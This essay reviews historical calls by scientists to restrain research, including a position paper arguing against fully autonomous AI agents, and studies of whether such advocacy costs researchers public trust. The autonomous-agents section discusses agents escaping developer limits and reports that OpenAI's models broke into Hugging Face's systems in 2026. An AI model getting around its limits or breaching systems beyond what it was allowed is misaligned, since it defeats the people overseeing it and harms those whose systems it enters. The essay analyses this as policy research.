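Asilomar's reputation as a success for self-regulation is partly undeserved. An article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that the scientists' own restraint was a small part of a longer process, in which mayors, doctors and residents also had a say. Nearly all the participants at Asilomar were life scientists, who could judge how likely a bacterium was to escape, but people who lived next to the laboratories had an equal interest in how much risk was acceptable.

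The 1974 letter also defined the problem narrowly. It discusses infection, cancer and the spread of resistance, but not whether people should redesign living things, who would own the results, or whether armies might use them. Because the scientists concentrated on containment, they could agree within months. Some of the broader questions came up again with genome editing forty years later. A team of AI researchers could make the same mistake by treating its model's false alarms as the whole problem and leaving out privacy.

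The births announced in 2018 also showed that a single team can ignore a voluntary call and do what everyone else has agreed not to do. Such calls restrain people who care what their colleagues think. The flu pause held partly because the researchers most likely to do the experiments had signed it. Far more people have the necessary skills and equipment in AI, so somebody is more likely to ignore a call.

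Restrictions can also cover more research than their supporters intended. Huxiu reported that 40 American projects suspended in 2025, during an earlier stage of the crackdown on gain-of-function research, would remain on hold under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous pathogen research, thought the policy's vague wording could make it either too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

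### Why famous cases mislead

These calls are famous partly because they are unusual. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, described suspensions of biomedical research as "almost unheard of" and knew of only one earlier American example, the recombinant DNA moratorium. Calls that nobody answers usually leave little record.

Suppose scientists have made 100 calls for restriction and ten worked. If historians remember nine of the ten successes but only nine of the 90 failures, half of the remembered calls will be successes, although the true success rate is one in ten. Nobody has a complete list of calls from which to work out the real rate. Spectacular failures such as the 2018 births are also easy to remember, so the bias does not always favour success and mainly affects quiet failures.

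The Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* presents the 2023 open letter on AI as the first repeat of the 1974 letter in half a century, omitting the well-known 2015 calls on genome editing. An earlier attempt by the physicist Leo Szilard is cited less often. In 1939 he asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and they refused. Some journals later agreed to hold papers back, but Soviet physicists noticed the lack of publications and took it as confirmation that fission had military uses.

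The five famous cases share people and methods, so they provide less evidence about how scientists in general would fare than five unrelated cases would. Berg signed the 1974 letter and the genome editing calls of 2015 and 2019. Esvelt and Church wrote about both gene drives and mirror life. The flu researchers modelled their pause partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium.

A restriction that follows a call may also have had other causes. The evidence that a call had an effect is strongest for recombinant DNA, because the letter asked for a meeting and guidelines, and the meeting's proposals became the core of the guidelines. The evidence is weaker for bird flu, because the government had already intervened over publication and might have stopped the experiments itself, perhaps for longer than a year, if the researchers had not.

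The absence of mirror bacteria does not yet show that calls for restraint worked, because nobody could have built one by 2026 anyway. The federal funding ban is better evidence. It largely follows a presidential order on dangerous pathogen research, which grew out of wider concerns about laboratory accidents, so some policy would probably have appeared without the *Science* article. But the article drew attention to mirror organisms, which made officials more likely to include them.

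The births of gene-edited babies in 2018 show that the 2015 calls for restraint did not prevent every attempt, but nobody knows how many other scientists would have tried without them. Many countries also had laws against creating such babies, so it is hard to tell how much the calls contributed to restraint elsewhere.

The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Who asked, and their link to the technology | Text | What was to stop | How it could resume | What followed |
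|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven scientists; at least four had done such experiments | Letter in *Science* from a National Academy committee | Research: two types of experiment | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate ways to prevent spread | Everyone complied; Asilomar meeting in 1975, NIH guidelines in 1976, then local rules |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both disputed studies | Letter in *Science* and *Nature* | Research: making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and work with the strains that already were | After 60 days, later extended until countries had reviewed their rules | Pause lasted a year; work resumed first outside the United States |
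| Gene drives, 2014 | Four scientists who proposed the method but had not built a drive | Research paper, with a companion article on regulation | Use without assessment and public discussion; research on drives that could spread in the wild without review | Approval of each proposed use | Guidance on safeguards, a National Academies report, commitments for field trials |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015, 2019 and 2025 | Developers of gene editing and other scientists; later, organisations for cell and gene therapy | Journal articles, a summit statement and a joint call by organisations | Use: births from edited embryos; one 2015 article also opposed embryo research | 2015: safety and broad agreement; 2019: national decisions after about five years; 2025: ten-year halt | Births announced in 2018; no global moratorium |
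| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria | Policy article in *Science* with a technical report | Research: work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and the production of key components | Compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous | A nonprofit to continue the discussion; US federal funding ban in 2026 |

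## What calls for restraint achieved in computer science and AI

The biologists mostly asked one another to stop experiments, while computing researchers have more often asked outsiders, such as a defence department, a phone maker or a police force, not to go ahead with using a finished system. Some of these calls followed tests of particular products, and others rested on arguments about a whole class of technology.

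### Internet voting for American troops

In January 2004 the US Department of Defense was preparing to let soldiers and other Americans abroad vote over the internet. Its Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE) covered 50 counties in seven states, and the department expected up to 100,000 votes in that year's primaries and presidential election. That was about a thousandth of the votes cast in the 2000 presidential election, but one of the seven states was Florida, where a margin of 537 votes had decided that election. The long-term aim was to serve about six million people.

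The department had recruited ten outside experts to look for weaknesses, as Kerns (2004) reported in *Internet voting system has flaws*. Four of them published their own report, *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004), which recommended shutting down development immediately. It also recommended that nobody try anything similar until engineers had fundamentally redesigned the internet and home computers, or some unforeseen breakthrough had solved the security problems. This was a moratorium, but its conditions were so demanding that it came close to a ban.

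The four experts had analysed SERVE's design without attacking the system. Its main weakness was that people would vote on their own computers. A virus could change a vote before it left the machine, and neither the voter nor the election officials might notice. Attackers beyond the reach of American law could also flood the servers, imitate the voting website or buy votes automatically. The experts wrote that nobody could estimate the probability of a successful attack, but that the attacks they feared most were easy to carry out. They looked for a safer version of SERVE and found none. As a starting point for a different system, they suggested voting kiosks that would not depend on the internet or unsecured PC software.

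The department could have answered that a small trial would show whether the fears were justified. Jefferson and colleagues rejected this in advance, because most people would take a trouble-free election as proof of safety even if a hidden attack had changed the result. Some invented numbers support them. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10%, and officials would miss 80% of attacks. If they notice nothing, the chance that an attack took place is still

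(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.98 = 8%.

The trial would have lowered the estimate only from 10% to 8%.

Three days after publication, The Register (2004) quoted the experts' verdict of a "serious and unacceptable risk" of election fraud. By early February the department had decided not to use SERVE in the 2004 elections because it could not guarantee that the votes would be legitimate. The report probably influenced the decision, given the timing. The department had asked these experts for recommendations, so it had little ground to object when they gave advice on policy. It could also cancel the project on its own, before anyone had used it to vote.

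The department remained interested in using the internet for elections after the call. Two years later, the same four experts published *Internet Voting Revisited* (2006), which covers the security and identity theft risks of a new system, the Interim Voting Assistance System.

### Scanning phones for images of child abuse

Many companies check uploaded pictures against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. They use perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or compresses a picture. End-to-end encryption prevents these checks because only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist at Princeton University, discussed possible ways around this in *Content Moderation for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2019), but was not yet ready to argue for or against them.

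Mayer and a graduate student, Anunay Kulshrestha, then designed such a system in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021). It uses cryptography to compare a picture's hash with the list without giving the service access to pictures that do not match. Some versions also hide the list from the user. One of these took about 27 seconds to check a picture against a million entries and missed almost 17% of slightly altered pictures. In the abstract, Kulshrestha and Mayer call their designs "practical for deployment on mobile devices" and give no warning against deploying them.

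In August 2021, the month the paper came out, Apple announced a similar system for photos being uploaded to iCloud, its storage service. Kulshrestha and Mayer responded in The Washington Post. According to a notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, the headline was that they had built a similar system and "concluded the tech was dangerous". The danger they described would exist even if the software worked correctly, because it matches pictures against whatever list it receives. A government could have the company add images of a protest or a banned book to that list, and users would have no way of knowing.

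Kulshrestha and Mayer wrote in the newspaper that they had already warned against their own design in their paper. But Twenning, Baier and Göbel (2023), in *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*, wrote that the two "do not judge whether or not it is ethical to use such a system". A reader who saw only the abstract of Kulshrestha and Mayer's paper could have taken the work as encouragement.

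Apple had abandoned its plan by December 2022. Privacy groups, cryptographers and many customers had also protested, so it is hard to say how much the two researchers contributed. But they had an unusual advantage as critics, because Apple could not easily claim that they had misunderstood the technology.

Some experts still thought that companies could scan phones safely. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, defended the idea after years of work on cryptography and child protection for the British government, though they stressed that they were not stating its policy. They answered three objections:

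- People can make harmless pictures that trigger a false match. Levy and Robinson replied that several independent checks take place before a report reaches the police.
- A government could add other material to the list. They proposed that child protection organisations keep one consistent list, with cryptographic proof that companies use only that list and with private audits of its contents.
- Offenders could disable the software. They agreed that this was a problem when offenders send pictures to each other, but not when an offender sends one to a child, because the child is unlikely to have tampered with the phone.

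Their answer to the second objection would make it hard to change the list secretly, but it would not stop a parliament from openly passing a law to extend the list to other material. Levy and Robinson acknowledged that the legal and policy problems were probably harder than the technical ones. According to the Social Science Research Council, the British government later admitted, shortly before the Online Safety Act passed in 2023, that the technology to scan encrypted messages securely did not exist.

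Apple's retreat also had legal consequences. In *Attorney General v. Apple, Inc* (2026), West Virginia's attorney general sued the company for failing to detect and report abuse images on iCloud, accusing it of selling a defective design, negligence, creating a public nuisance and breaking consumer protection law. According to the complaint, Apple made 267 reports to the American clearing house for such images in 2023, while Google made more than 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million. The state cites the abandoned plan as evidence that Apple knew of an alternative, although it also argues that the planned tools would have been inadequate.

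The number of reports is a poor measure of how many children a company protects. Levy and Robinson pointed out that the same clearing house received 29.4 million reports in 2021 and sent 102,842 to Britain's National Crime Agency, which passed 20,038 to local police. Even so, more than 6,500 people in Britain were arrested or interviewed voluntarily over child abuse offences that year, and authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Nobody knows how many of these cases began with a company's report, but society would lose some of that benefit if companies heeded calls against scanning.

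### Face analysis

*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known audit of face analysis, contains no call for a ban. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program misclassified about 35% of the darker-skinned women, but none of the three misclassified more than 1% of the lighter-skinned men.

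An overall accuracy figure can hide a gap like this. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test set, and a program gets 35% of them wrong but only 1% of everyone else, its total error rate is

0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.7%.

Buolamwini and Gebru wanted companies to test on more balanced sets of faces and to report results for each group. All three companies they had audited responded by releasing new versions, and a follow-up audit in 2019 found that these made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women. But a program that recognises everyone equally well is also better at identifying people in a crowd, so anyone who objected to surveillance still had at least as much reason to object.

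On 30 June 2020 the US Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, called for an immediate suspension of government and private use of facial recognition wherever it would foreseeably harm people's established rights. The committee cited the technology's bias and the damage to those rights. Earlier that month, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM had left the market for general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft had announced limits on sales to the police. The committee's statement came too late to have caused these decisions. The audits probably contributed to them, as did the protests.

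The open letter to Springer that same month asked it not to publish a forthcoming paper, and asked all publishers to refuse similar work. Its signatories argued that arrest and conviction records show whom the police and courts have pursued, so a program trained on them cannot learn who is a criminal, however accurate it seems. Springer did not publish the paper, but said it had rejected it after peer review, so the letter may have made no difference.

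The European Union's AI Act has prohibited several uses of face analysis since February 2025. Companies may not build recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, or use AI to infer employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. No one may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Police may identify faces in public in real time only for certain serious purposes. These rules depend on how people use the technology, so a company cannot avoid them by making its software more accurate. They resemble the committee's request more than anything in *Gender Shades*, but they followed years of negotiation that involved many other groups.

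### Chatbots as therapists

By 2025 millions of people were using chatbots that companies marketed for therapy or wellness. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) examined whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind these chatbots, met the standards for human therapists. They identified 17 features of good care from ten American and British guidelines and therapy manuals, then ran two sets of experiments.

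In one experiment, Moore and colleagues gave five models short descriptions of invented people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles. After each description, they asked questions such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time, and the largest model from Meta did so 75% of the time. None of the models showed stigma towards people with ordinary troubles. The researchers acknowledged that such answers may not predict how a model treats a client.

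The other experiments were closer to therapy. A psychiatrist on the team wrote two messages for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. In one message, the client claimed to be dead and wondered why people were behaving so normally. A good reply had to say that the client was probably alive. The researchers sent the messages on their own and after long extracts from real therapy sessions. GPT-4o graded the replies by answering a narrow question about each, and its grades agreed closely with those of two team members who checked 100 replies.

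The models gave inappropriate replies at least 20% of the time on average, while 16 human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. Models did well on mania but badly on delusions, where GPT-4o and Meta's largest model gave appropriate replies only about 45% of the time. The models achieved these results with detailed instructions based on the guidelines, which greatly improved their performance.

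Five chatbots already available to the public did worse, with about half of their replies appropriate. For Noni, from the therapy platform 7cups, the share was only about 40%, or four replies out of ten. With a sample that small, its true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The messages were also deliberately difficult, so the result is weak evidence of how often Noni fails in ordinary conversation.

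Moore and colleagues concluded that LLMs should not replace therapists, and called for "precautionary restrictions". They supported other uses, such as training therapists or helping clients find one. They also argued that therapy needs a relationship with someone who has an identity and something at stake, and that an LLM has neither. This argument does not depend on the failure rates, so if it is right, even a model that passed every test should not replace a therapist.

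The comparison with human therapists leaves out people who have no therapist. Moore and colleagues reported that only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it. For the others, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help, and the experiments did not compare the two. One randomised trial had found that a specially trained chatbot reduced some symptoms more than being on a waiting list did. But its organisers had excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and clinicians had reviewed every message the chatbot sent.

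The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law on 1 August 2025, about three months after the study appeared. It forbids anyone from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make independent treatment decisions or detect emotions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

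This is close to what Moore and colleagues wanted, but they did not start it. According to the legislature's record, *HB1806* (2025), Representative Bob Morgan filed the bill on 27 January, the House passed it 105–0 on 7 April, and the Senate passed it 56–0 in May. The study could have influenced the later stages, but there was little need for its support because nobody in either chamber voted against the bill.

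The law also differs from the study in two ways. It exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, which may allow some general chatbots that people use for therapy. It also has no end date, whereas Moore and colleagues limited their findings to systems substantially similar to those of April 2025. AI companies have replaced the models in the study several times since then, so the old failure rates cannot show whether current models are safe. The law does not require anyone to repeat the tests.

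### Fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, called for a ban on the most independent kind of AI agent. Their paper has the form of a position paper. They divided systems into five levels:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
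| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what input | Which tools exist and what they do |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once the agent has started |

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, industry surveys, product descriptions and news articles, and grouped them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value, they asked what happens as a system moves up the levels. They found that agents could become more helpful and efficient, but the risks to privacy, security and safety would grow. They were most worried about safety, because an agent that can write its own code might get around limits its developers had set.

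Part of the argument is that mistakes build up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time per step completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time, but at 99.99% per step it does so 99% of the time. This argument therefore weakens as models improve, and agents can also notice and correct their own errors. The worry that models will escape their limits does not weaken in the same way, because a more capable model may be better at getting around them.

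The paper's historical example is a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing the output of different warning systems. The example supports keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions. It is less relevant to an agent that rewrites a website and can restore the old version.

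Mitchell and colleagues answered two opposing views. Some people do not distinguish between levels of agent, and the authors argued that their scale would reduce the confusion. Others want full autonomy because it could teach scientists about human intelligence, or because they expect artificial general intelligence to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. The authors argued that people should keep some control over even the most capable systems.

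They also concluded that fully autonomous agents had no clear benefit, which fits poorly with their own finding that helpfulness and efficiency can rise with autonomy. The two claims could both hold if multi-step agents already provide most of those benefits, but the paper did not measure how much full autonomy adds.

The wording of the ban is also unclear, because the paper defines a fully autonomous agent in two ways. In the table of levels, it is an agent that creates and runs new code. In the introduction, it must also do so "beyond predefined constraints". The first definition would ban a programming assistant that writes a script and runs it inside a sealed test environment, but the second would not.

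Other researchers quickly took up the subject. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites the paper and proposes its own scale of autonomy, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes a similar position. Developers kept building more autonomous agents. By late 2026, agents that write and run code were ordinary commercial products and produced most of the new code at the leading AI companies. Many had limits on what they could access, so not all would count as fully autonomous under the stricter definition.

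Those limits sometimes fail. Mitchell and her three co-authors all worked at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into in 2026. The incident is better evidence for their warning than anything they could cite in 2025. Even so, the scientists' open letter of October 2026 asked for much less than a ban on developing such agents.

### Measured failures and general arguments

The calls about particular systems appear to have done well and the general call about agents badly, but the evidence behind each makes this pattern less clear.

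| Case | Evidence about a particular system | More general argument | Result | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet voting | Analysis of the design, without a test attack | Nobody can secure votes cast on home computers | The department cancelled its plan for 2004 | Few; the department acted within weeks |
| Scanning for abuse images | A working design by the authors | Governments could change the list | Apple abandoned a similar plan | Protests by many other groups |
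| Face analysis | Error rates of three commercial programs | Surveillance and crime prediction violate rights | Better software, limits on police sales, later EU prohibitions | Protests against the police; years of negotiation |
| Chatbots as therapists | Failure rates of models and commercial chatbots | Therapy needs a human relationship | Illinois banned the use | Legislators had begun before the study appeared |
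| Autonomous agents | None | Risk grows as people give up control | Companies continued | Strong demand and many competing developers |

Only the face analysis and therapy cases involved measured failure rates. The researchers who measured failures in face analysis did not ask for a restriction, and the therapy law was already under way. The voting experts had the clearest success, but they measured nothing and said that nobody could estimate the probability of an attack. Kulshrestha and Mayer objected to a use of their design that would be possible even if the design worked perfectly.

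Five cases are too few to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the kind of evidence affects whether a call succeeds. Even if we generously assume that the first four calls succeeded because they concerned particular systems and the fifth failed because it was general, the one failure would fall on the general call by chance one time in five if the kind of evidence made no difference. Three successes and two failures that matched the kinds of evidence perfectly, the least likely split, would still happen by chance one time in ten.

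A reliable comparison would need many more. Suppose 40% of calls based on a measured failure really succeed, compared with 20% of those based on a general argument. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level, researchers would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)² = 78

calls of each kind. They would also have to include the ones that nobody remembers, since famous cases are a biased sample.

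Even a large sample could mislead, because people with evidence about one product tend to ask one organisation to give up one use of it, while people with a general argument tend to ask a whole industry to give up a technology. The Department of Defense could cancel SERVE on its own and lose little, but a company that stopped building autonomous agents would lose customers to its rivals. The experts who opposed SERVE might have failed with the same arguments if a dozen companies had already been selling internet voting to millions of satisfied users.

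When a call for restraint is based on a measured failure, the developer can also fix the failure instead of obeying the call. That is a good outcome if the failure was the whole problem. Moore and colleagues seem to have foreseen that it might not be, and said explicitly that developers should not treat their experiments as a benchmark to optimise. A company could train its chatbot to give good replies to all ten messages without making it safe for someone in a crisis.

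## Whether a call costs its authors trust or employment

Calling for a restriction may harm the researchers who do it, even if the call succeeds. Readers might see them as campaigners and trust their results less, and an employer might object. Social scientists have tested the loss of trust in experiments, mostly using fictional climate scientists. The evidence about employment consists of a few disputed cases.

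### Experiments with an invented scientist

Many scientists assume that credibility falls steadily as advocacy increases. *Scientists as communicators* (Kotcher, Vraga and colleagues, 2014) describes a model of this kind, in which public statements range from pure science to pure advocacy. In this model, scientists risk more credibility the more a statement depends on a judgment about what people ought to do.

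They tested the model in the summer of 2014 and published the results in 2017. According to Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, the sample was a nationally representative group of 1,235 Americans, whom the researchers recruited online. All of them read a short biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional scientist with a PhD. Some learned that he was a climate scientist, others that he was the chief meteorologist at a local television station. Each person then read one of six Facebook posts, chosen at random, in which Wilson did one of the following:

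- reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million;
- added information about the risks and effects of climate change;
- discussed the pros and cons of two policies;
- urged people to act, without saying how;
- asked for limits on emissions from coal power plants;
- asked for more nuclear power plants.

Participants rated Wilson's credibility and whether science or personal politics motivated him. They also said how much they trusted climate scientists or weathercasters in general.

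Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reported that the drop was slight. The coal post did not measurably lower it, although it asked for "strict limits", as the blogger dana1981 noted in *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* (2017). This contradicts the model, because both posts endorsed a specific policy. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants in 2014. The researchers suggested that some readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power.

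The experiment could have missed a small loss of trust. If a sixth of the sample, about 206 people, read each post, the smallest difference between two posts that the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level was

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 206) = 0.28 standard deviations.

Wilson was an older white man, and a member of the team pointed out in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust* that women and non-white scientists might have less freedom to advocate. The study's participants saw only a post promoting an interview.

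In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues used Dr Wilson again, this time as the author of a newspaper article. In late 2015 they showed 2,453 American adults one of twelve versions. The article was about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change, and either described only the dangers, added a mild proposal, or added a controversial one. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring hand-washing signs, and the controversial one was a law requiring every American to get a yearly flu shot. Participants then rated Wilson on nine qualities, such as honesty and competence, using an eight-point scale.

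The call for compulsory flu shots lowered his credibility by 0.38 points compared with the article that only described the dangers. Calls for severe weather alerts, tax rebates for solar panels and, more surprisingly, restrictions on building near the coast each raised it by 0.26 to 0.30 points. The other four proposals made no clear difference. These figures come from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which fixed errors in the data but left the conclusions unchanged.

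Controversy alone does not explain the pattern. People in a pretest rated the controversial climate proposal 3.8 out of 5 for controversy, close to the 4.1 for compulsory flu shots, but the climate proposal had almost no effect on credibility. Beall and colleagues suggest that a vaccine mandate feels more personal because it applies to everyone, whereas few people own coastal land.

If they are right, the Parkinson's team has little to fear from the public. A rule against insurers screening phone calls would restrict very few readers and protect many. Researchers who asked for a ban on a chatbot that millions of people enjoy would be closer to Dr Wilson's position when he demanded flu shots.

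### Protests and elections

Scientists can lose more trust by protesting than by giving lectures and talking to the media. For *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) asked 491 Americans to read about two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave public lectures and talked to the media. Participants considered the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but agreed with both scientists' messages about equally.

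In a second experiment with 636 people, the activist's profile mentioned a recent arrest for trying to block trains, while the other scientist taught and organised lectures. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.7 and the other scientist's at 8.2. They also trusted the activist's field less, rating it 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.5 for the other scientist's field. Each participant read about both scientists, so the contrast may have made the differences larger than they would be in ordinary life.

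The largest loss of trust followed the journal *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden over Donald Trump for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) studied the effect on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the others read about the journal's new visual design.

Trump supporters who read about the endorsement considered *Nature* much less well informed and less impartial than those who read about the design did. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, 37% of the Trump supporters who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement also slightly lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general. Biden supporters'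 trust hardly rose, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

The table gives the main results in standard deviations. The studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough.

| Study | What the scientist or journal did | Change in perceived credibility or expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Beall and colleagues | Asked for limits on coastal building | +0.18 |
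| Beall and colleagues | Asked for limits on medicinal marijuana | −0.12, which could be chance |
| Beall and colleagues | Asked for compulsory flu shots | −0.27 |
| Thürmer and colleagues | Attended rallies and wrote to politicians | −0.15 |
| Thürmer and colleagues | Tried to block trains | −0.63 |
| Zhang | Endorsed Biden | −0.85 among Trump supporters, +0.11 among Biden supporters |

A paper's call for restriction is more like the requests about coastal building and marijuana than like a blocked railway or an election endorsement. The main exception would be a call that attacked a party or a politician.

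### What people say they want

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, slightly more than the 19% who disagreed that scientists should communicate their findings to politicians. About a quarter took no side on such questions.

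Right-leaning and conservative people were less likely to approve of scientists' engagement in society and policymaking. In an American survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans thought scientists should take an active part in policy debates.

An experiment that reports only averages can hide how such a minority reacts. Suppose 23% of readers lowered their rating of an author by half a standard deviation after seeing a call for restriction, and nobody else reacted. The average would fall by about 0.12 standard deviations (0.23 × 0.5), too little for the 2014 experiment to detect reliably. Cologna and colleagues warn that even a small distrusting minority can affect how policymakers use evidence, particularly if it includes powerful people.

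No published experiment appears to test whether AI researchers lose trust by calling for restrictions. The nearest evidence comes from American surveys reported in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025). In February 2025, respondents rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at 2.97 out of 5 and that of scientists in general at 3.56. The lowest score for AI scientists, 2.33, concerned the unintended consequences of their work. A researcher who asks for limits is responding to that worry and might gain trust, but the request could also persuade people that the worry was justified.

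Opinions of AI scientists were less partisan. In 2025, liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did on Walter and colleagues' overall five-point scale, compared with a gap of 0.85 points for scientists in general. The gap for climate scientists was 1.32 points in 2023. AI researchers may therefore face a weaker partisan reaction than the climate scientists studied in most of these experiments, at least until the parties take opposing positions on AI.

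All these studies asked the public, but most readers of a machine learning paper are other researchers. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes scientists' fear of losing credibility with the public from their fear that colleagues will doubt their ability to produce objective knowledge. Colleagues review papers and decide whom to hire, so their opinion could matter more to a young author than the public's.

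### When every paper contains a call

None of the experiments shows what would happen if calls became normal. Participants judged one or two scientists or a single journal, while everything else they knew about science stayed the same.

A simple model shows the problem. Let T be people's trust in an author when nobody in the field makes calls, and let X be the share of papers that contain one. An author who makes a call loses b for doing so, and every author loses cX because of the field's general reputation. Trust is then

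T − b − cX for authors who make a call, and T − cX for authors who do not.

An experiment that compares a paper containing a call with one that doesn't measures only the effect of a single call on trust. If every paper in a field came to include a call, the norm itself might have a further effect on trust in all researchers. An experiment could therefore correctly find that a single call is harmless even if the norm would reduce trust in everyone. The further effect could also be positive, because people might come to regard such calls as a normal part of responsible research. Kotcher and colleagues and Zhang did ask about trust in scientists as a group, but only after a single message.

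In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. A practice might therefore provoke less anger as people get used to it. But those who expected an endorsement may already have trusted *Nature* less for that reason, and the experiment would not have measured that earlier loss. Zhang measured trust only once, shortly after people read the message, and so could not tell how long the effect lasted.

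Readers could also stop paying attention to calls for restrictions if authors are expected to make them. Suppose five of every 100 new AI systems need a restriction. While calls are unusual, authors call for restricting four of those five systems and two of the other 95, so two in three calls are right. Once calls are expected, authors call for restricting all five, but also 60 of the other 95, so only 5 of the 65 calls, or about 8%, are right.

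A government agency with time to examine ten systems could have checked all six of the original calls and found four dangerous systems. The norm would have produced one more correct call, but an agency that picked ten of the 65 calls at random would have found fewer than one dangerous system on average.

The agency could do better if the calls differed in quality, for example if some gave failure rates and others only general worries. But authors who must write something have little reason to make it specific. After a few years, routine calls might resemble ICML's ready-made impact statement, which authors may copy word for word.

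Repeated false alarms could also damage trust in the field. *Below the Surface* (2026) argues that scientists lose public trust when they keep announcing revolutions that never come, and that the disappointment extends to science as a whole. The argument concerns promises, but warnings about harms that never happen might have a similar effect. A warning might even look unnecessary because people heeded it and prevented the harm. If insurers obeyed the Parkinson's team, for example, nobody would be wrongly refused cover.

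### Disputes with employers

Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades* and co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper discussed the energy use of large language models, the prejudices in their training data, and the risk that people would mistake fluent text for understanding. It advised developers to consider these problems before building a model and to document their data, but did not ask for a ban.

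Google and Gebru agree that managers wanted the authors either to withdraw the paper or to remove the names of Google employees. They disagree about most of the rest:

- According to Google, the authors submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru then set conditions for staying. The company did not accept them and treated her message as a resignation.
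- According to Gebru, managers would not properly explain who had objected or why. She asked for an explanation and offered to agree on a leaving date if she did not get one. Google then dismissed her at once, citing an email in which she had criticised its record on diversity to colleagues.

The paper appeared in March 2021. By then Google had also dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell later joined Hugging Face, where she was lead author on the 2025 call to ban fully autonomous agents.

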